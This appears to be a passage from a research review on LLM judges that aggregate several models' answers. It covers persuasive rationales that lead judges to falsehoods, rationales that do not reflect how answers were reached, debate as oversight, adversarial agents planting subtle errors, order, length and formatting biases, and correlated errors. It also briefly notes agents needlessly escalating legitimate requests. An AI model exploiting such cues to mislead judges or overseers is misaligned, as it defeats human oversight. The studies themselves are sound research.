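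For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when the word limit for explanations was 90 to 120. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter explanations left out useful detail, while longer ones gave the persuasive copy more room for rhetoric. Mistral 7B became easier to mislead again as the limit rose, but Phi-4 14B changed little.

The judges' confidence ratings were not a reliable sign of error. The judges usually rated their confidence lower when they chose the falsehood, but Phi-4's ratings stayed fairly high. Human review of only the low-confidence verdicts would therefore miss many of Phi-4's errors.

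The experiment probably makes the problem look worse than it would be among ordinary collaborating models. Only the copy defending the falsehood could use persuasion, whereas specialists normally have the same instructions whether they are right or wrong. The judge also never saw the two answers without explanations. Some of these small models might have chosen the misconceptions anyway, so the override rate doesn't measure how many errors the persuasion caused.

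### How much reasons influence a reader

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, took questions that a reader model had already answered correctly, had another model argue for a particular wrong answer, and measured how often the reader adopted it. They used general models without fine-tuning, and the readers worked zero-shot.

Some of the persuading models produced a separate block of thinking before their message. On general-knowledge questions, showing the reader this thinking alongside the message raised the success rate by an average of 21 points. In a closer study, the rate rose from 46.3% to 65.8%. When Zhao and colleagues substituted another model's thinking about the same question, the rate fell to 32.4%, lower than with no thinking. Readers were therefore sensitive to reasons that didn't fit the message, although the next section describes how much of the original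 gain could come from length alone.

Weaker readers were easier to persuade, but the persuader's strength mattered much less. Readers that thought before answering were also harder to mislead. Their thinking lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader's thinking was hidden and 10.4 points when it was visible. This supports using a judge that reasons before giving a verdict, which the judges in the previous study of long reasoning could not do.

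A prompt telling readers to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims also reduced persuasion. But Zhao and colleagues warn that such a prompt can make a model less willing to accept a valid correction. A judge given that prompt might therefore reject the correct answer when only one collaborator gives it.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a peer's reasoning from that of its answer. Three copies of a general model answered independently and then read one another's responses. The study measured the probability of the peer's answer divided by that of the reader's original answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only the peer's answer multiplied this ratio by about 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied it by about 3.7. The reasoning had more influence in all three models tested, though it may have revealed the answer even without the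 final line that stated it.

This effect is large compared with the small gain in ranking quality that Ji and colleagues found. The experiments used different models and questions, but together they suggest that reasons can change verdicts more than they improve their accuracy.

### Rationales that do not explain the answer

A model may settle on an answer before it writes its rationale, so the rationale may not show how it reached that answer. Batra and colleagues tested this by letting each model read the other responses, then forcing it to choose an option before it wrote any reasoning. In 65.4% of the cases where Qwen3.5-9B later changed its answer, it had already chosen the new answer at this point. When the model reconsidered without seeing other responses, the figure was 22.3%. The corresponding figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B.

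The reasoning in these cases reads as if it led to the new answer, but the answer was predictable before the model wrote the reasoning. Reasoning may still matter in other cases, since many other changes were not predictable in advance. A judge also reads other models' responses and then explains its choice, so an operator can't rely on its explanation to show why it chose one candidate.

The problem also affects the collaborators' rationales. Batra and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, which found that written reasoning can misrepresent the computation behind an answer. Because a language model generates text that fits what came before it, a collaborator whose answer comes from a misconception can still produce a textbook-style explanation, with clear steps and the right vocabulary. Those qualities make the rationale convincing even when the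 answer is false.

Correct answers can also come with bad reasons. In pilot tests for *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal saw models reach correct answers to math problems through illogical steps. They suspected that the models had memorized the answers, so they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, but the models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. A judge that rejects answers with wrong reasoning will therefore reject some correct ones, as Claude did with Qwen's factual answers.

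Fine-tuning on rationales might make this worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, compared two ways of fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B, an older small model, on each of 18 tasks. One version learned to produce only the answer, and the other a rationale followed by the answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the training rationales, and Zhu and colleagues kept those that led to the correct answer.

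The rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four sets of math problems, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. They helped most on the harder tasks. On easier ones, such as sentiment classification, adding rationales could therefore give the judge more to read but make the collaborator's answers less accurate.

One reason to expect fluent but faulty rationales is that training raises the probability of each word in the example, given the words before it. In the dosage question, the explanation of 1,200 mg contains more than twenty words and numbers, but the mistake comes from missing one idea, that there are four doses a day. A model can learn to predict most of the explanation without learning that idea. Keeping every rationale with a correct final answer can also let bad reasoning into the training data. Zhu and colleagues briefly checked for this but did not test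 whether the resulting models' rationales would mislead a judge.

Their method did improve reliability. They measured a model's confidence by how often ten attempts at a question gave the same answer. Fine-tuning usually makes confidence a worse match for accuracy, and training with rationales reduced this harm on 12 of the tasks. In the five tasks where it helped most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.506 to 0.059. A program could give the judge this measure alongside the rationale, so the judge would not have to infer confidence from the writing.

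### Opposing arguments

Misleading reasons may matter less when the judge also reads the case against them. Irving and colleagues used this idea in 2018 when they proposed having two models debate while a less capable judge decides who is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes mixed results from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so part of the benefit had come from the debaters revealing evidence. Kenton and colleagues gave weak judges all the information on math, coding and logic questions, and found that debate had little or no benefit over consultancy. Some earlier experiments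 had made the consultant defend an assigned answer even if it was wrong, which made consultancy look worse than it would be in normal use.

Elasky and colleagues removed that handicap. In their experiment, a model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker zero-shot judge read the problem, the solution and the arguments, then marked the solution correct or incorrect. None of the models was fine-tuned for the task. The tests were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles, all with answers that a program could check.

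The next table shows the change in macro-F1 when the judge read a debate rather than the proposer's arguments alone. Here macro-F1 gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. The last column, from the same team's post about the experiment, shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached the right verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Own checking, consultancy → debate |
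|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions, and the critic was better than the judge at recognizing whether a solution was correct. In the two pairs with no clear benefit, the critic had little or no such advantage, and the judge often summarized the criticism without checking it. With five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking from each other or from the models' general ability.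 A simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points.

A programming problem shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposed solution rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases, found no fault and accepted the solution. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and showed that, with three nodes, the program would allow a total of 3 when the minimum is 5. The judge checked this and rejected the solution.

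In another case, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge had the code, which would have confirmed the objection. Instead, it wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, which the program didn't have, and used that rule to dismiss the objection.

The successful case also shows that a judge doesn't need to be able to solve a problem to benefit from an argument about it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the grid puzzles alone, but reading a debate improved its verdicts on Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions. Code and puzzles are unusually well suited to this because the judge can test an objection against the program or the grid, but many questions that call for specialists have no such test.

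Collaborators that answer independently can't rebut one another, but this may not be a serious loss. When Elasky and colleagues cut the debates down to the critic's opening speech, the judges' performance didn't measurably change in the pairs where debate had helped.

An independent collaborator still differs from a critic because it hasn't read the answer it contradicts. In the dosage example, the rationale for 1,200 mg multiplies one dose by four, but nothing in it shows that the other candidates stopped at a single dose, so the judge has to notice the conflict itself. A developer could ask another model to criticize the candidates before the judge reads them. This would require extra calls, and it wouldn't help if the critic shared the collaborators' misconception.

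### Learning whom to trust

A judge that can't assess an argument could rely on how often its author has been right before. Batra and colleagues tested the effect of such information by adding invented descriptions of a response's author. Changing the author's stated record on similar questions from poor to strong multiplied the odds of the author's answer by between 1.8 and 6.7, depending on the model. Changing the author from a member of the public to a professor multiplied them by no more than 2.2. The models therefore gave more weight to a record than to a title, but they also relied on records that were made up.

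Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, built a system that learns such records as it answers questions. Each model starts with a credibility score, for example 0.5. After each question, the system updates the score c:

new c = c × (1 + η·s·r).

The reward r runs from −1 for a misleading final answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution s measures how much the model influenced that answer, and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.2 and a model's contribution is 0.5, a good answer raises its score from 0.5 to 0.55, and a misleading one lowers it to 0.45. A coordinating model then reads the responses and the scores and writes the final answer.

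The test used teams of five small general models, three of which were instructed to introduce subtle errors. The models were not fine-tuned for the tasks, and in the main experiments they exchanged messages before giving their final responses, unlike independent collaborators. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, judged the rewards and contributions.

The scores usually helped. A team of Qwen2.5 models got 75.5% of school math problems right, 10.5 points more than when the coordinator didn't see the scores. But majority voting did better. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that errors in judging each model's contribution to a calculation distorted the scores. Voting could do well despite the hostile majority because some of the hostile models switched to the correct answer during the discussion.

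Replacing GPT-4o mini with a 3-billion-parameter judge lowered the Qwen team's accuracy by 54%. If a judge rewards a persuasive model for leading the team to a wrong answer, the update rule raises that model's score and gives it more influence on the next question. Three such mistakes would raise the score in the example above from 0.5 to about 0.67. With independent collaborators, a judge already misled by a fluent specialist could learn to trust that specialist even more.

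Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable judge would reduce these errors, but might make the team unnecessary if it could answer the questions itself. An operator with labelled questions can avoid the problem by using them to calculate each specialist's record. A separate record for each field would make sense, because a single score could lead the judge to trust a good tax specialist on a medical question.

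## Experiments that change order, repetition and style

A judge's verdict can change even when the arguments in its prompt stay the same. Researchers have tested this by reordering the candidate responses, by repeating or padding one of them, by rewriting it in another tone or format, and by rewording the judge's instructions. In most of these tests, a zero-shot judge chooses the better of two complete responses. The responses often include explanations, but they don't come from models fine-tuned for the question.

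### Holding the content fixed

Order is the easiest influence to isolate, because a researcher can swap two responses without changing their text. With more candidates, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moves the correct one through every position in turn. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave judges two identical responses, so any preference had to come from position.

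Length bias is harder to test, because a longer answer may be more complete. Soumik built two kinds of pairs. In the first, a model expanded a short answer to almost three times its length without adding facts. In the second, a program cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length. A judge biased toward length picks the longer response in both, while one that chooses by quality picks it only in the second. To test formatting, Soumik wrote the same content as plain prose and as markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type, and showed each pair in both orders.

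Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, extended this approach to twelve biases in a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They started from pairs in which people had preferred one response. For seven of the biases, a model added the cue, such as a confident tone, to the worse response and removed it from the better one. A second model discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which response was better. Two people checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that 97 kept the original preference. To test for popularity bias, the researchers left both responses unchanged and added a statement that most people preferred the worse one.

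A judge may also change its verdict at random. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the random changes:

excess = (share of verdicts that change with the cue) − (share that change on a plain repeat).

Qwen3.8-27B changed about 9% of its verdicts on open-ended questions when it received the same prompt again. If adding a cue changed 15% of the verdicts, that would be only about 6 percentage points more than repetition alone.

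A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased, for example by always picking the first response. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that Qwen3-8B had the strongest position bias, even though it gave nearly the same verdicts each time it saw the same pairs.

### Biases that persist in stronger judges

Position bias has become much weaker. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of the responses changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For two judges from 2024, the figures were 37 and 21. Telling the newer judges that most people preferred the worse response also had little effect.

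Order can still matter a lot on some tasks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when judges had to choose one of two summaries, swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Two competent summaries may be almost equally good, so a slight bias toward one position can decide the verdict. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B reversed 7.7% of its verdicts on ordinary conversations but 25.3% on harder questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on the harder questions.

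In tests with up to 160 candidates, *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models increasingly favoured early candidates as the list grew. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) used only four candidate answers for each of 97 math problems, and reordering them made little difference on average but changed the result on individual problems.

Tone and padding still affect the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that an emotional rewrite or an invented citation in the better response changed the 2026 judges' verdicts. All five also judged the better response less favorably when it was padded, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. Earlier tests had mostly padded the worse response, which makes a judge that penalizes padding look accurate. A specialist's correct but long-winded rationale could therefore lose to a concise wrong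 one.

These results don't show how often that would happen. In the tests of tone and padding, both responses reached the correct answer and differed only in clarity and coherence. An emotional rewrite may have made the better one less clear, which would be a fair reason to reject it.

Whether a judge seems to prefer longer answers also depends on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. But two of the same models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, clearly favoured the longer version in Soumik's expanded pairs. A correlation across ordinary responses, which also differ in quality, can miss a preference that appears when the content is fixed.

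Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. The formatting score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. It was between 0.68 and 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.40 for Llama, and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while all the judges except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time.

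The next table shows how often the cues in JudgeBiasBench turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Claimed majority | Position | All twelve biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
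| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% |

The stronger judges are less affected by most cues, but length and formatting still cause errors. These rates include verdicts that changed at random, which makes the strong judges look worse than they are. With the cues added, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, compared with more than 21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

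### Remedies

Some working systems do not correct for these biases. The judge in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* runs three times with the candidates in the same order each time, and the paper lists uncorrected order, length and format biases as limitations.

Soumik compared nine remedies on judges available in 2025. One of them, requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 65.2% on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels. On LLMBar, where the worse response is superficially attractive, agreement rose from 74.0% to 87.0%. Claude's markdown score also fell from 0.68 to 0.49. Most of the other judges improved less. None of the remedies reliably reduced the preference for length, and step-by-step analysis made GPT-4o, which had been almost neutral, favor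 longer responses.

Another remedy was to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time, and declare a tie if the verdicts differed. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%, but lowered GPT-4o's on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3%. One response is always better on LLMBar, so every tie is an error. On MT-Bench, people called 24% of the pairs ties, so part of Flash's gain may come from declaring more ties. A judge that has to give a final answer can't use this rule, although a changed verdict is still a sign that the choice is uncertain.

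Rewording the judge's role has had mixed results. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), seeing other people's supposed answers changed some of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts. Telling the model to think independently restored 44.0% of these verdicts, reminding it of its accountability restored 28.3%, and telling it to be vigilant restored 19.0%, but their ranking varied between datasets. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes more specific prompts, which name the bias in advance or have the judge criticise its first verdict and decide again.

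A general instruction to ignore order may not be enough. Lukassen and colleagues gave every judge this instruction, but order still affected all eight typed decision models they tested. Most of these are language models fine-tuned to return probabilities instead of text. Averaging each model's probabilities over both orders removed the bias by construction.

Zhou and colleagues trained the judge on examples in which the worse response had misleading cues. Before training, such cues overturned 26.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts. Training with these examples reduced that to 10.8%, while similar training without them reduced it to 20.7%. However, on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the judge agreed with the correct labels 49.7% of the time when trained with the examples and 53.4% when trained without them. The trained judge is also no longer zero-shot.

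### Keeping one trace per answer

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, combined several of these ideas in a system that needs no training or labelled questions. They used 220 competition math problems and four general reasoning models, not fine-tuned specialists. The models were Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GLM-Z1-9B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters.

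The researchers tested every combination of three models. Each model normally wrote three reasoning traces, the worked solutions that serve here as rationales, so a full pool contained nine. On average, 83.6% of the pools contained a correct answer, but a majority vote chose it in only 72.2%. The same three models then acted as zero-shot judges:

1. A program finds each model's most frequent answer. If it is the same for all three, the system reports it and stops.
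2. Otherwise, the program groups the traces by answer and keeps one trace for each, with a maximum of four answers. An answer with six supporters now takes up no more of the prompt's candidate list than an answer with one.
3. Qwen3-8B rewrites each trace in plain prose. Its instructions are to keep every statement, number and equation, even if something looks wrong, and to stay within 15% of the original length.
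4. Each judge reads the rewritten traces and picks an answer or "none". If all three pick the same answer, the system reports it.
5. If they disagree, each judge gets a second prompt. Its own choice appears once, and the most popular of the other answers appears twice, with a different trace the second time. If the pool has no second trace for that answer, the program reverses the order instead.

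The last step puts the judge's choice in the minority. The judge should keep a choice based on the reasoning more often than a weak one. The table compares this retest with three alternatives.

| Second prompt | Wrong choices changed | Right choices changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 44.2% | 11.7% | 32.5 points |
| Order reversed | 48.3% | 14.0% | 34.3 points |
| Rival answer repeated, same trace | 56.2% | 18.9% | 37.3 points |
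| Rival answer repeated, different trace | 59.8% | 19.1% | 40.7 points |

Repeating a trace changed more of the judges' choices than reversing the order did. Repetition adds no new argument, so the judges were responding partly to the repetition itself.

Lee and colleagues prefer the last version because the difference is largest. An unchanged choice was also a better sign of correctness in that version, where right choices were about 2.0 times as likely as wrong ones to stay the same, compared with 1.6 times when the judge saw the same prompt again. But a changed choice was a better sign of error when the same prompt was repeated. Wrong choices then changed 3.8 times as often as right ones, compared with 3.1 times in the last version.

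The selection rule relies mainly on survival. Let J be the number of judges, H(a) the number that chose answer a both times, and S(a) the number that chose it the second time. The system reports a if

H(a) > 0 and S(a) > J/2.

With three judges, at least two must choose the answer in the retest, and at least one of them must have chosen it in the first round. If no answer qualifies, the system reports the majority choice from the first round. If the first round had no majority, it reports the answer with the most votes over both rounds.

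Suppose the pool for the dosage question contains several traces for each answer. Two judges first choose 300 mg and one chooses 1,200 mg. In the retest, one judge switches from 300 mg to 1,200 mg and the other two repeat their choices. The system reports 1,200 mg, which lost the first round but now has the support of two judges, one of whom chose it both times.

### Gains, and where rewriting hurt

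The system averaged between 74.2% and 78.3%, depending on the combination of models. It scored 3.2 to 6.2 points higher than majority voting, which was always the strongest competing method. It also scored 1.8 to 4.3 points higher than repeated attempts by the best single model, even though Lee and colleagues chose that model after seeing the results and gave it a larger token budget. The system recovered 53.6% of the available correct answers that majority voting missed and kept 98.4% of those it got right.

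Rewriting and retesting each raised accuracy by a few points. When the models disagreed, accuracy was 63.4% with rewriting and 61.3% without it. When the judges disagreed too, accuracy was 41.6% with the minority retest, 39.3% with reversed order and 37.6% with no second prompt. Fewer than half (46.9%) of the choices that survived the minority retest in these hardest cases were right.

Lee and colleagues tested rewriting with 12 pairings of a judge and a pool. Rewriting improved accuracy in eight, made no difference in one and reduced it in three. Nemotron's accuracy fell the most, from 63.7% to 60.9%, when it judged the pool from Phi, GLM and itself. Phi lost one point on the same pool, and Qwen lost 0.9 points on the pool from Qwen, GLM and Nemotron. Phi gained the most, rising from 65.0% to 70.7% on the pool from Qwen, Phi and GLM. One possible reason for the losses is that headings and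 lists had helped some judges follow a calculation.

Rewriting a trace does not protect a judge from persuasive content. In one problem, the task is to count the ways 4 × 5 tiles can cover a 20 × 24 rectangle. A wrong trace contains the false claim that every such tiling must be a regular grid, and the rewritten trace keeps that claim in similar words.

Other cues remain after rewriting. The rewritten traces keep roughly their original lengths, and the program lists the most popular answer first, so a judge that favours early candidates would still favour the majority. A classifier using only formatting still identified which of three models had written a trace 72.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% before rewriting and about 33% by chance. A judge that prefers models like itself might therefore still recognise their traces.

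### When repetition is evidence

Keeping one trace per answer removes a source of bias, but it can throw away information. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two choose A and one chooses B. The probability of these votes is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 if A is right and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 if B is right, so A is seven times as likely as B. A judge given one trace per answer doesn't have the vote counts and has to choose between A and B from the text of the traces.

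This advantage disappears if the two models that chose A always give the same answer. Lee and colleagues' system first reduces each model's repeated attempts to one answer, which accounts for the dependence among those attempts.

Models also stop answering independently if they see how popular each answer is. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents that saw popularity counts chose differently than they did alone, and the group's choices became harder to predict. Letting models discuss their answers before the judge reads them could have the same effect.

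Overriding a sound majority can make decisions worse. *DiscernBench* (2026) tests whether agents cooperate with legitimate requests or escalate them. Replacing a language model that combined three specialists' recommendations with a majority vote generally led to fewer needless escalations and more consistent decisions under pressure. In one routine case, the language model had let one specialist's concern outweigh two recommendations to cooperate. The vote could not settle cases where all three specialists disagreed.

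A developer can show the judge one trace per answer and still use the count, by having a program combine the judge's ranking with the number of collaborators that gave each answer, as in rank-weighted voting. The count deserves more weight when labelled questions show that the collaborators' errors are nearly independent, or when the judge lacks the knowledge to check their reasoning. It deserves less when the collaborators share a base model, or when correct answers are often outnumbered and the judge has proved able to recognise them.

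## Surveys of errors that models share

The more often collaborators make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that an answer is correct. Researchers have measured these shared mistakes by asking many existing models the same questions and comparing the answers. Except where noted, the models were general ones that had not been fine-tuned for the task, and no judge read their answers or rationales.

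### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three sets of model responses. Two come from public leaderboards. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. In the third set, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

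On HELM's multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random errors.

Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors, even when they came from different companies. When both were wrong, one of Meta's Llama models and the model it derives from gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as their shared lineage would suggest. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

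Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how each feature of a pair of models relates to the pair's agreement on errors, with the other features held fixed. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On HELM, where architectures are often secret, a shared company added 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, with agreement rising by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation of accuracy in either model, and by more when both were accurate. The accurate models that a developer would most like to combine therefore tend to have the most similar errors.

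### Correcting for chance

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this with a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, each question has m options, and wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, then

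c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions do not count as fully disagreeing.

Suppose two models that are each 90% accurate agree on 85% of four-option questions, while two that are each 50% accurate agree on 60%. Independent models would agree on 81.3% of questions at 90% accuracy and 33.3% at 50% accuracy. The first pair therefore has a κ of about 0.20 and the second has a κ of 0.40, even though the first pair agrees more often.

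Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, although the two studies are not fully independent because both drew on the same leaderboard.

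### Judges that resemble the models they read

The same similarity affects judging. Goel and colleagues had nine general models mark other models' free-text answers as correct or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

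The correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across the judges. Some of this correlation arises because more accurate models resemble the judges more and also deserve better marks. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that shares a collaborator's misconception will accept the collaborator's wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues showed a simple form of the effect by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the same company, and models more accurate than the judge scored too low. Unlike an answer key, a judge that reads rationales can revise its answer, but neither study had judges choose among several candidates with rationales. If the effect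 carries over, the judge is most likely to reject a specialist that is more accurate than it is.

### Later measurements

Work from 2026 mostly confirms that models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models by the earlier formula for the variance of an average. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

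Models also share errors on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim at the rate

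p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

They used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate of joint errors was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type, the rate of joint errors was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

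By the formula, if two related models each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Replacing one with an equally accurate outsider lowers ρ to 0.26 and the joint rate to 8.2%. But if the outsider accepts 25% of false claims, the joint rate is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost.

Model family can even be a misleading guide to which models share errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. When teams of models replaced a single judge, the team whose errors least resembled that judge's gained 10.0 points, and the team whose errors most resembled the judge's gained 3.0. With only six teams, this comparison is suggestive at best.

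Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared errors than model family. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when a program compressed them together instead of separately. They corrected this measure for length and for the characters used. Pairs whose writing had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, though the association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controls for accuracy and meaning. Groups of five models chosen for having less structure in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups.

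Tieman and Markou's measure of shared error also includes how often both models fail, which Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out. They take every question that at least one model gets wrong, then multiply the share of these that both get wrong by the share of those joint failures where both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two pairs of models each give matching answers on 60% of their joint failures, but one pair fails jointly on 20% of these questions and the other on 80%. The first pair scores 12% and the second 48%. The first pair is far more useful to combine, because when one of its models is wrong, the other is usually right.

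With real models too, the correlations between pairs can underestimate how often the whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%). Chen then fitted a Gaussian copula, the kind of model that Turkmen and colleagues used, to the correlations between pairs, and it predicted only 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were just 17 such problems, but the prediction is below the 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

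### Four routes by which an error spreads

**A common base model.** Two specialists fine-tuned from one base start with the same knowledge and the same gaps. Kim and colleagues found higher agreement between models that share an architecture, but this is indirect evidence, since two models can have the same design without sharing any weights. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained many adapters to predict brain activity and found that their errors stayed similar when the random seed, adapter size or subset of training data changed, but became much less alike when the base model changed. However, predicting brain activity is very different from answering questions.

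In *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) fine-tuned language models for one task, classifying psychological defence mechanisms in conversations. They combined the models by voting, without a judge or rationales. The scores are macro-F1 on 472 test items.

| Voters | Score |
|---|---|
| One fine-tuned Ministral model | 0.307 |
| Five Ministral models, trained on different parts of the data | 0.373 |
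| Six Ministral models, trained by two methods | 0.391 |
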